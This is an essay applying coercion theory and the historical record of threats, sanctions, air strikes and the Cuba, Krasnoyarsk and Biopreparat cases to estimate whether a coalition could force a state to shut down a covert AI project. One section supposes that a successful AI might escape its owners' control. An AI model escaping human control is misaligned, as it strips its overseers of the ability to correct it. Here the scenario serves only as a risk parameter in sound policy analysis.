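Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* explains why greater strength may not make a state's threats more likely to succeed. He uses a version of the ultimatum game in which one player proposes how to divide something, the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal means war. Asking for more brings a larger gain if the target accepts, but makes refusal more likely. Strong states have less to fear from a war, so they accept that risk and ask for more.

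Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and the coercer thinks war would cost the target anything from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely. If war would cost the coercer 10, its best demand has a 37.5 percent chance of refusal. If the coercer grows stronger, so that war would cost it only 2, it raises its demand and the chance of refusal goes up to 47.5 percent. Sechser also expects threats to succeed more often against targets that look resolute, because coercers ask less of them.

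A strong coalition that finds a secret AI site might keep adding demands, first for the site's closure, then for all its chips, then for inspectors in every laboratory in the country. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a book on American coercion of weaker states, attributes some failures to demands too severe for the target to accept.

Strength causes a second problem because the target expects the coercer to make more demands later. In 1939, Stalin wanted a naval base, a new border and several islands from Finland to protect Leningrad from a German attack. According to Fearon, the Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use these gains to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked and eventually took more territory than it had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers.

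Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that even a target worried about its reputation will give way if the challenger offsets the reputational loss with side payments or a smaller demand. But strong challengers tend to misjudge the size of that loss. In the example, suppose E is really 70 but the coalition thinks it is 20. The coalition offers a concession of 10 and believes that a 55 percent chance of punishment will be enough, when the owner won't stop unless the chance is at least 80 percent.

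Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe the general trade-off that power makes a threat more believable and a promise of restraint less so. Their remedy is a reputation for restraint. They report support for the theory from a survey experiment that asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China. This is some evidence about how people judge threats and promises, though ordinary Americans may not reason like the leaders who would have to close a secret laboratory.

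For AI, E could be very large. A state that gives up its covert project while the coalition's own AI keeps improving will be weaker at the next confrontation. Fearon describes this problem for strategic territory, where the thing conceded is itself a source of power. Limits on the coalition's own projects would probably reassure the owner more than a promise to make no further demands. Fearon adds that war over such territory is possible only if the states can't divide it finely enough to trade it a little at a time. Chips are easy to divide, so an owner could surrender them in batches and receive something for each one. A model's weights are harder to hand over in parts, because a complete copy might be all the coalition needs.

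When compliance takes time, Schelling advises taking a pledge or a hostage. British air commanders who bombed rebellious villages in Arab lands demanded literal hostages. A state caught running a covert AI project might place some of its chips in a third country and forfeit them if it restarted the work.

### Proof, and what inspectors see

A coalition can punish only what it knows about. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that can secretly invest in arms and a rival that can attack before they are ready. The first step is whether arming is worth it at all. In their formal appendix, it isn't if

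δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k

Here w_T(1) and w_T(0) are what the state would get from a war with and without the new arms, δ discounts that future gain, and k is the cost of the investment. If arming is worth it and the rival can see it, the rival can threaten a preventive war, so the state doesn't arm and nobody fights. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to present the weapons as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

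The less likely the coalition is to punish a state it catches, the more often it must catch secret projects to deter them. Suppose a project costs 20 to start, success is worth 100, and a state that is caught and punished loses 200 instead. If punishment is certain on detection, catching about 27 percent of projects is enough to make starting one unprofitable. If the coalition punishes only half of those it catches, it needs to catch about 53 percent. Better inspection can therefore make up for a weaker threat, but only up to the point where inspectors catch every project.

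If detection is too weak, rivals may attack innocent states. Suppose an attack always works, costs the rival 120 and spares it a loss of 300. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the rival is more than 40 percent sure that there is a project. If states cheated often enough to push suspicion above that level, rivals would always attack and cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. If they cheated less, rivals would never attack without evidence, and cheating would be worthwhile again. So suspicion settles at 40 percent, and 60 percent of the attacks made without evidence hit states that had no project. If an attack costs only 60, that share rises to 80 percent. Cheap, effective sabotage of data centres could therefore make false accusations more dangerous, putting at risk, for example, a secret site whose chips only run weather forecasts.

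More inspection can endanger the inspected state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and then states refuse limits that they would otherwise prefer to an arms race. Iraq's government had this reason to keep weapons inspectors out, since inspectors looking for forbidden weapons could also have recorded the size and location of its other forces for its enemies to use.

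Once a state is caught with a covert AI project, the coalition has less reason to trust it and will probably want to see more than it did before. Suppose the owner hands over a full list of its sites and chips, and this raises the chance that an attack works from 0.5 to 0.8. With L = 300 and K = 200, the value of attacking to the coalition rises from 150, which is below K, to 240, which is above it. By complying, the owner has made an empty threat credible. Other checks would expose less. For example, the owner could destroy chips in front of inspectors at a neutral site, which proves that those chips are gone but not that there are no others.

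### Acting before the project finishes

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) adds time to the problem. One state works on a nuclear weapon while another gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. If they have no deal, the second state waits to attack until success seems imminent, because the programme may stall by itself and make an attack needless. Waiting also leaves the outcome partly to luck, since the second state may not notice a breakthrough until it is too late, or may attack a programme that was further from success than it looked.

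Progress affects both inequalities. Suppose the owner of a covert AI project would gain 1,000 from success and the coalition would lose 3,000. A project with a 10 percent chance of success is then worth 100 to the owner, and stopping it spares the coalition an expected loss of 300, as before. If the coalition loses 200 by acting, and acting works half the time, it will act only when the project's chance of success passes about 13 percent. From 19 percent, even certain punishment doesn't outweigh the project's value to its owner, who won't give way, so the coalition has to use force or accept the project. The threat therefore works only between those two points. If the coalition loses 300 by acting, the threat doesn't work at any point.

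The coalition can reopen the gap by changing its terms. In later work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal, but a late one needs the threat of immediate conflict and more generous terms. A state that expects the more generous offer will refuse the early one and keep working. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes from the 2016 model that better intelligence, sabotage or a stronger ability to attack can discourage one state from building weapons and encourage another.

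All this assumes that somebody can tell roughly how close a project is, which is doubtful with AI. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) lists the scale of computing and research needed for key AI capabilities among the important unknowns. The paper is based partly on interviews with national security leaders, including the retired general Jack Shanahan, who described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

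If the owner thinks its chance of success is 25 percent and the coalition thinks it is 10 percent, the owner won't stop and the coalition won't act. A coalition that waits for a clear sign that the project is nearly finished might not get one, and a nervous coalition could wrongly believe it has seen one. Uncertainty also makes it hard to choose a deadline, because the coalition can't be sure that a three-month ultimatum will expire before the project is finished.

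### A prize that may seem decisive

Fearon's second problem, broken promises, is the more serious one if AI could shift the balance of power. Suppose two states dispute benefits worth 1 a year, and each later year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. A war would do damage worth 3 to the coalition. Today the owner of the covert project would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war, but that chance will rise to 60 percent if the project succeeds next year.

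If the coalition fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 3, or 4. If it waits, it can get at most the full 1 this year. After that, the ower will take as much as it can without provoking a war, leaving the coalition 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, which is less than 4, so the coalition attacks. If the project would raise the owner's chance to only 35 percent, waiting could be worth 4.15, and the coalition would accept a deal.

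The owner might sincerely promise not to exploit its new power, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. In this model, expecting a much worse peace gives the coalition a reason to fight, even if it doesn't fear an attack by the owner. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that this kind of commitment problem adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it.

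Some people expect the shift to be far larger than in this example. Pruet and colleagues cite widely read essays on how even a small lead in AI could become decisive. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over supposedly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. The two governments could agree to share what the AI produces, but the one that controlled it could change its mind. In the Bas and Coe model of nuclear weapons, the two sides still reach a bargain once one has the bomb, in which its rival concedes more and no war follows. A state that expects a rival's AI to be decisive may not expect to be offered any bargain afterwards.

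A belief in a decisive prize raises the stakes for both sides. If V and L double in the example while the cost of acting stays at 200, the coalition expects to gain 300 by acting, so its threat becomes credible. But the project's value to its owner also rises, to 200, so the owner still doesn't stop. The coalition then attacks a project it would have tolerated at the lower stakes.

### If both sides fear losing control

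Fear of the AI itself could make a peaceful shutdown easier. Suppose the owner's leaders believe that a successful AI would have a 10 percent chance of escaping their control, at a loss to them of 5,000. Success is then worth 400 to them on average instead of 1,000. A project with a 10 percent chance of success is worth only 40, and they will stop if they see a 25 percent chance of punishment. The same fear makes the coalition more willing to act, since it has more to lose, so its threat is more believable.

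But a state caught running a covert project has presumably already considered this danger and gone ahead. Its leaders may trust their engineers more than foreigners do. Or they may expect the coalition to build an equally dangerous AI anyway, so stopping their own project wouldn't remove much of the danger. Fear can help persuade them to stop only if they believe the others will hold back too.

Safety fears could also let the owner back down without humiliation. Schelling remarks that if the Americans left Guantánamo because Castro had turned off the water, they would appear to have submitted, but if an earthquake had dried up the supply, they could leave because the base had become uneconomical. A serious accident inside a covert project might similarly let its government close the site on safety grounds. The coalition would have to resist claiming victory.

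### A coalition that holds

Most of these models have one coercer, but an embargo on a covert project may need several. Suppose an embargo by a group of states and a chip supplier's home country has a 50 percent chance of working. If the project continues, the group loses 200 and the supplier's country loses 100. The embargo would cost the group 80 and the supplier's country 60. Their combined expected gain is 150 and their combined cost is 140, so the embargo is worthwhile for them as a whole. But the supplier's country expects to gain only 50, less than its cost of 60, so it refuses to join. Without it, the chance of success drops to 30 percent. The group then expects to gain only 60 at a cost of 80, so it gives up the embargo too.

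A payment of 15 to the supplier's country would save the embargo and leave everybody slightly better off. The project's owner could break the embargo up again by offering that country a bit more. The coalition's members also have to lift their sanctions together, because the owner gains little from complying if only some of them do.

A shared fear of losing control of AI should make each coalition member more willing to do its part, but a belief that AI will be decisive could make some less willing. If the coalition's leader has the most advanced declared AI, a smaller member may wonder whether closing the rival's project would leave it facing one dominant power instead of two competing ones.

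## What the record of threats, sanctions and air strikes shows

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 of them, or about 41 percent. That is the nearest thing to a general success rate for compellence, but it is not a direct estimate of q, the chance that a shutdown succeeds in time. Most of the threats went to weak states, none concerned AI, and the dataset doesn't record how long the targets took to give way.

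### Military threats

The dataset includes only threats that came with an explicit demand for material change. Sechser left out threats between states already at war, threats to rebels or terrorists, and demands so vague that the target might not have understood them. He kept possible bluffs, because a bluff is often obvious only in hindsight.

He also counted a threat as successful only if the target complied voluntarily. Saddam Hussein rejected the demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition then drove his army out, so the threat counts as a failure even though the coalition got what it wanted. The 41 percent therefore understates how often challengers got their way, whether by threat or by force. This matters for q because a coalition that destroys a covert AI project has also stopped it.

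The rate varies a lot between groups of threats:

| Group of threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger mobilised troops or made some other show of force | 81 of 162 (50%) |
| No show of force | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 (36%) |
| Challenger spent less | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Nuclear-armed challenger, non-nuclear target | 6 of 33 (18%) |
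| All other combinations | 81 of 177 (46%) |

Shows of force may persuade targets, or the challengers who mobilise may simply be the ones who intend to carry out their threats. Either way, a coalition that relied on secret access to the project's computers couldn't make a similar show of force.

Surprisingly, the military spending figures suggest that threats from stronger challengers succeed less often. Sechser thinks this fits his argument that a challenger's strength raises the reputational stakes and so gives the target more reason to resist. But weak states presumably also make threats only when they have an unusual reason to expect success, so the figures don't show that a coalition would do better with a smaller army. Sechser warns that these simple comparisons can't replace an analysis that controls for other differences between the cases.

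Nuclear weapons don't seem to help much either. Of the six successes against non-nuclear states, only the Soviet threat to France during the 1956 Suez crisis could plausibly have involved the use of nuclear weapons. With just 33 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 34 percent. *Standoffs*, a chapter by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, concludes that nuclear-armed states have no more success with compellent threats than other states, even when they have nuclear superiority. Downes and Glaser (2024) are slightly more positive in *Compelling with the Bomb*. They find a 30 percent success rate for nuclear compellence, and expect it to work better when the state making the threat can do far more nuclear damage than its opponent. A coalition wouldn't have that advantage against an owner with a large nuclear arsenal.

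Sechser also compares the 41 percent success rate he found with the 59 and 50 percent found in two earlier studies of deterrence. Deterrence succeeded more often, as Schelling would have expected, but the gap isn't enormous. Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

### Sanctions: a third, or one in twenty

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) assessed 204 attempts to change a state's behaviour with sanctions between 1914 and 2000. It gave each attempt two scores, each from 1 to 4, for how far the sender got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this standard, 70 attempts (34 percent) succeeded.

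The standard is generous, since sanctions count as a success if they contribute modestly to a goal that the sender partly achieves (3 × 3). With a covert AI project, partly achieving the goal might mean that half the chips were still running.

Success also depended on the goal. Sanctions meant to bring about a modest change of policy worked 51 percent of the time, while those meant to weaken a state's military potential or force some other major change worked about 30 percent of the time. Hufbauer and colleagues add that sanctions seldom succeed in weakening the military potential of an important power. For a demand to close a secret AI site, 30 percent is probably the better guide, because a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power won't see closing its project as a modest change. However, an earlier edition of the book used nuclear nonproliferation as an example of a modest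 goal, which would put such a demand in the 51 percent group.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes that the second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* had claimed among 115 cases, and accepted five. He thought that force had settled 18 of the others, including both world wars, that the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, and that six were ordinary commercial disputes. He couldn't decide about the remaining three. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of under 5 percent. Removing the cases he thought didn't belong in the dataset raises the rate to 6 percent, or 9 percent if the three undecided cases count as successes.

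The five remaining cases are not very encouraging, because only one, in which South Korea cancelled a nuclear plant, looks much like a forced shutdown. In the other four, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, El Salvador agreed not to release three prisoners of its own, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel, and Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China.

Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, debated Pape in the same journal, in an exchange that included *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The 2007 edition still reported a success rate of about a third. But Elliott cautions in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that it is hard to generalise because the data are qualitative, the cases differ greatly, and the statistical models fit the outcomes poorly.

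Much of the gap between 34 and 5 percent comes from Pape's decision to credit sanctions only when nothing else explains the result better. That is the right test for a coalition that has ruled out force, perhaps because the project's owner has nuclear weapons. A coalition willing to fight can also count some of the 18 cases Pape attributes to force, since it doesn't care which kind of pressure closes the site. But it would have to consider the harm a war could do, because two of those 18 cases are world wars.

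Researchers also disagree about whether more economic pain makes a target more likely to give in. Hufbauer and colleagues found that the cost to the target was one of the more reliable predictors of success. Pape found no significant relationship. He points to Iraq, where sanctions removed 48 percent of national income for over five years without making the government yield. Both could be partly right if pain helps mainly with demands that the target doesn't care much about. A rival that thinks its AI project is vital may hold out as Iraq did, and a chip embargo on a large economy would almost certainly hurt less than the sanctions on Iraq.

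Unlike Sechser's data, the sanctions data include durations. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* gives an average of 4.4 years for successful episodes and 8.5 years for failures. In Pape's much smaller group of successes and doubtful cases, the average was 14 months. If the work left on projects is spread evenly between zero and five years, a halt after 14 months would come in time for 77 percent of them, but a halt after 4.4 years for only 12 percent.

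### Two allies that gave way

South Korea suffered no measured economic loss in the case that Pape accepted. It had planned to buy a plant from France for reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, which yields plutonium that can be used in bombs. The United States and Canada pressed it to cancel the purchase, and in 1976 it did. Hufbauer says that the mere threat of sanctions was enough, but Pape finds the causes "quite unclear" and credits sanctions because he had no firm evidence for another explanation.

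Taiwan made a similar promise in the same year. Hufbauer and colleagues count this as a success too, but Pape counts it as a failure, because Taiwan went on reprocessing fuel. The work didn't end until 1988, when a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States and American officials insisted that Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. The case can be read as evidence that pressure works or that it produces false promises. It can also be read as evidence that pressure works on the second attempt, with an informant's help and after twelve years, by which time a covert AI project could probably have finished.

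Both governments relied on the United States to protect them from a much larger or more heavily armed neighbour, which made it unusually easy for Washington to put pressure on them. It only had to hint that it might stop helping, without bombing anything or organising an embargo. It could also press again if the first promise proved worthless, as it did with Taiwan.

Threatening to withdraw protection can backfire, because an ally left on its own has more reason to want a bomb. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a study of West Germany, Gene Gerzhoy argues that a protector succeeds by combining the threat to leave with a believable assurance that it will stay if the ally complies, provided the ally depends on it militarily. In the terms used earlier, the protector controls both the harm from refusing and the concession for complying.

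The same method might work on a secret AI project in a country that relies on the United States for defence and chips. Neither the United States nor China has a protector that could use it on them.

### Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq then began a larger nuclear programme in secret and turned to enriching uranium, which doesn't require a reactor.

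Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, although it also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Dan Reiter had already questioned how much danger the attack removed, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor. The new programme was not monitored in this way. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe it as extensive and note that inspectors largely missed it until 1991.

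It is hard to say whether the strike on Osirak succeeded. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, so a coalition that wanted to delay a rival by a decade could cite it as a model. But nobody knows how far Iraq would have got with the reactor, and if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the strike led Iraq to replace a site Israel could see with a hidden programme. An attack on a covert AI project could similarly lead the rival to hide its later projects so well that nobody finds them.

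Comparing programmes that other states bombed with programmes they left alone doesn't settle whether bombing works, because the two groups differ in other ways. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, when the two had fought before, when the owner was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. The states that get bombed therefore tend to be bitter enemies of the attacker, and they may well have more reason than others to rebuild. If bombed programmes often come back, that could be because bombing doesn't work, or because their owners were always going to be the most stubborn.

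### The states that never start

Sanctions have a similar problem. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that American sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting them. Miller argues that leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they begin, and those who depend heavily on the United States decide that a weapon isn't worth it. The only governments left to sanction are isolated and inward-looking, and sanctions can't hurt them much.

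Suppose that 20 states want a nuclear weapon. Fifteen depend on the United States and would stop if it threatened them, and the other five wouldn't. If nobody expects the threat, all 20 start programmes and 15 stop when threatened, a success rate of 75 percent. If the United States announces its policy in advance, only the five that wouldn't stop start programmes. The success rate is then zero, even though five programmes were started instead of 20.

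This may be roughly what happened. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in those years. But Miller also found that the more a state depended on the United States, the less likely it was to start a programme. Julia MacDonald, reviewing his later book in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, thought its case for sanctions was convincing.

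South Korea and Taiwan fit this explanation well. Both started their nuclear weapons programs before Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, so they didn't yet know that they would have to give way. Later states in their position could learn from what happened to them.

The chance of stopping a covert AI project after it is detected depends on when the project started. A government that hides chips before anyone has announced a penalty might have misjudged how others would react, and might stop once it finds out. A government that starts after signing a treaty that includes penalties has already considered them and gone ahead. A clear advance threat should therefore reduce the number of projects but make the remaining ones harder to stop. The threat would seem to have failed if it were judged only by its success against detected projects, because that measure leaves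 out the projects it deterred.

Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Governments choose whom to threaten, and in 163 of Sechser's 210 episodes they chose a target that spent less on its military than they did. A government that expects a refusal will often make no threat, so the cases most likely to fail don't appear in the data as failures. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. In an AI crisis, the coalition couldn't choose an easy target, because the target would be whichever state had cheated.

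### From weak states to nuclear-armed equals

Sechser breaks his 210 episodes down into 242 pairs of challenger and target, and one major power threatened another in only 20 of them. Some of the 20 predate nuclear weapons, such as Japan's demands on the Soviet Union in the 1930s and Germany's on Britain and France in 1939. He doesn't report a separate success rate for the 20, and a rate based on so few cases would be imprecise. If 10 had succeeded, for instance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

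Sanctions seem to have a low success rate against rivals. Hufbauer reports that they succeeded in 46 percent of episodes when relations had been cordial, but only 18 percent when relations had been antagonistic, and most of the successes against antagonists involved military force or the threat of it. He says the Soviet Union, China and modern Russia have not been amenable to Western sanctions. Autocracies also held out more often than democracies. Since 1970, sanctions have succeeded in 15 of 53 episodes with major security or policy goals, and in none of the ten that aimed to disrupt a military adventure.

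These differences probably have real causes. South Korea could not threaten Washington with anything comparable to the loss of American protection. Iraq couldn't stop Israel's aircraft in 1981 and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China or the United States could respond to a strike on a data centre by striking the attacker's data centres, or worse. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so their work can't show how such an exchange would go. A great power is also more likely to think it could win the race for advanced AI, which would make it value its project more.

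The best argument that sanctions could work between the United States and China is probably that they trade a great deal with each other, whereas the Soviet Union traded little with the West and so had little to lose. Hufbauer found that sanctions work best on friends and close trading partners. The United States and China are close trading partners but not friends, and very few past cases involve countries with that kind of relationship.

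### What q could be

For a weak or dependent state, reasonable starting points are the success rates of 41 percent for military threats, 50 percent for threats with a show of force, and 46 percent for sanctions against friendly states. If a threat works 45 percent of the time, the coalition is willing to attack after a refusal, and half of those attacks stop the project for long enough, the total rises to 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 73 percent. The one-half is a guess, and Osirak is a reason not to make it much higher. Some targets would also give way too late, and some would promise to stop and then carry on, as Taiwan did. A probability of about 0.3 to 0.7 therefore seems defensible. A coalition that relied on sanctions alone should expect a lower chance of success, and a much lower one by Pape's count.

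For a nuclear-armed great power, the nearest figures are lower, and each has something wrong with it.

| Nearest evidence | Success rate | Why it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Threats by nuclear-armed states against non-nuclear ones (Sechser) | 18% | The targets had no nuclear weapons of their own |
| Nuclear compellence (Downes and Glaser) | 30% | Success is likelier with a large nuclear advantage, which a coalition wouldn't have |
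| Sanctions against antagonistic states (Hufbauer) | 18% | Most targets of sanctions were much smaller than the sender |
| Sanctions for major policy changes (Hufbauer and colleagues) | 30% | The targets include many small states |

Most of these problems suggest that the true rate is lower. Force would add little, because the coalition would seldom dare to use it. That puts q at perhaps 0.05 to 0.3. In the earlier example, with an invented D of 0.30, the total risk is 19 percent if q is 0.7 and 37 percent if q is 0.1.

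The range for a great power is less precise than it looks, because it was derived by adjusting success rates from cases with other kinds of target. None of these datasets has a group of cases in which one nuclear-armed power tried to make an equal give up a project that both thought might be decisive. Someone could argue for 0.5, on the grounds that both governments would fear losing control of the AI, or for nearly zero, and these data would not rule out either estimate.

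## Four cases in which a rival was caught: Cuba, Krasnoyarsk, Biopreparat and Iran

Between 1962 and 1989, Western governments caught the Soviet Union in three weapons projects that it had denied or promised not to have. The Soviet Union could have answered an attack on any of them with nuclear weapons, so these cases are closer to a covert AI project in China or the United States than most of the threats in Sechser's data. But neither side thought that any of these projects would decide the whole contest between them. Iran was far weaker than the Soviet Union, and other states have spent more than twenty years trying almost every kind of pressure on it. Unlike Sechser's data, these four cases include dates, so they give some idea of T, the time from detection to a halt. They can't give a success rate, because they are few and hand-picked.

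### Cuba: two weeks

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, where they would be within range of much of the United States. No treaty forbade this, but Soviet diplomats had assured Washington that Cuba was receiving only defensive weapons.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that there were missiles in Cuba, but most of his analysts thought Moscow wouldn't take the risk. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites. Analysts compared the pictures with missile manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, and President Kennedy saw the results on 16 October. He and his advisers argued in secret for most of a week before he told the public. Envoys took the photographs to allied leaders, and the American ambassador displayed them at the United Nations. The photographs were good proof because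 few other things look like a missile site.

Kennedy demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, and ordered the navy to stop any ship bringing more weapons. He called this a quarantine, because a blockade is an act of war. It did not remove the missiles already in Cuba, just as a chip embargo does not remove the chips a country already has. The alternative was an air strike, but General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded it, told Kennedy that it would destroy at best 90 percent of the known missiles. Kennedy kept the strike as a threat and assembled an invasion force.

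Kennedy also made two offers. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba. On the evening of 27 October, his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret, and said he needed an answer the next day. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next morning, 14 days after the photographs were taken and six days after the public demand. The trade stayed secret for years, so anyone who judged the crisis in the meantime would have given the threats all the credit.

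By then the CIA believed that all 24 launchers for the medium-range missiles were working. The halt came too late to prevent this, but that didn't matter because the Soviet Union could still ship finished missiles back.

Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans counted 42 missiles on the decks of departing ships. They didn't know that there were also about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons on the island, which could have been used against an invading army. Moscow took those home in December by its own decision, and the Americans learned of them only decades later.

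A coalition facing a secret data centre could hardly expect a repeat of Cuba. In 1962 the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons and overwhelming forces in the region, and the missiles were outside Soviet territory. Khrushchev also got to keep the missiles and only had to move them out of Cuba.

### Krasnoyarsk: more than six years

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles and allowed each superpower to build large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward. The Soviet Union broke this rule by building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), the radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

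An American satellite first spotted the large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in July 1983, after several years of construction. Cloud and the long northern nights had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Others may not find a project early even if it is large.

The two sides then argued about what the building was for. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, while American officials said it could direct a nationwide missile defence. In an internal report in 1986, the CIA concluded that the building was an early-warning radar and that its builders had chosen the site to be near transport and save money. The CIA didn't release the report until 2000 (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). The radar broke the treaty whether it was for early warning or missile defence, but the American public heard the more alarming explanation,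 that it was for missile defence.

In September 1987, Soviet officials let members of Congress walk through the Krasnoyarsk radar site and take about a thousand photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* reported that the visitors disputed that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, although a Soviet arms control official had privately conceded in December 1986 that it did.

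The United States also took a long time to choose a penalty. The Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations" by the United States, the arms control agency wanted the old charges cleared up before any new treaty, and the State Department preferred to write clearer treaties in future. By 1988 the United States was firm that it would sign no further strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union had dismantled the radar's two main buildings and destroyed their foundations, according to a briefing paper in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. American officials also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given the country legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty.

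Moscow gave way gradually. In October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped construction for a year. In a memo the next month, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, six senior officials suggested trading the radar for limits on American radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle its equipment if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. In September 1988 Shevardnadze was still asking for such a promise, and he also proposed turning the site into an international space centre. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, one ambassador said the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'".

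A year later Gorbachev dropped the conditions. He wrote to President Bush in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar, and Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October. Shevardnadze claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, though he had signed the 1987 memo. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that American officials did not see evidence of dismantling until May 1990.

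Of the four cases, Krasnoyarsk is the best evidence that bargaining can stop a nuclear-armed rival. The Soviet Union gave up the radar without any use of force and, in the end, got nothing specific in return. But the radar was unfinished and the Soviets could live without it, whereas Gorbachev badly wanted the next arms treaty. In the earlier inequality, V was small and the Americans could withhold a lot. A government that expects its AI project to win it a decisive advantage would be in nearly the opposite position.

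In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, the American officials Nitze and Timbie told the Secretary of State in 1988 that the Soviet Union had to destroy both antennas and the buildings under them, but could keep the power supply and support structures. Their test was whether building such a radar again would take as long as negotiators had assumed in 1972. This test is more useful than asking whether a site has closed, and it would suit an AI project too.

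### Biopreparat: no confirmed end

In the same month that Shevardnadze confessed about the radar, the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a much worse violation. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then built an enormous programme to make them. Part of it operated as Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical agency. In *Biohazard*, its former deputy chief, Alibek, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

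An early clue came in 1979, when at least 68 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western agencies had collected plenty of other intelligence by the mid-1980s, but Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, thinks it took Pasechnik's account to get the attention of top politicians. Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in every inspection that followed.

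The British and American governments pressed their case in private. President Bush didn't raise it when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, and the two ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal protest only in May 1990. Soviet documents published by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that the Foreign Ministry suggested being slightly more open in January 1990, but backed down when the defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials. The day after the May protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Gorbachev a very selective history of the programme. In August Shevardnadze told the American Secretary of State, "We have no biological weapons."

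A leader who wants to comply may first have to find out what his own officials are hiding. The same could happen with a covert AI project run by a security service.

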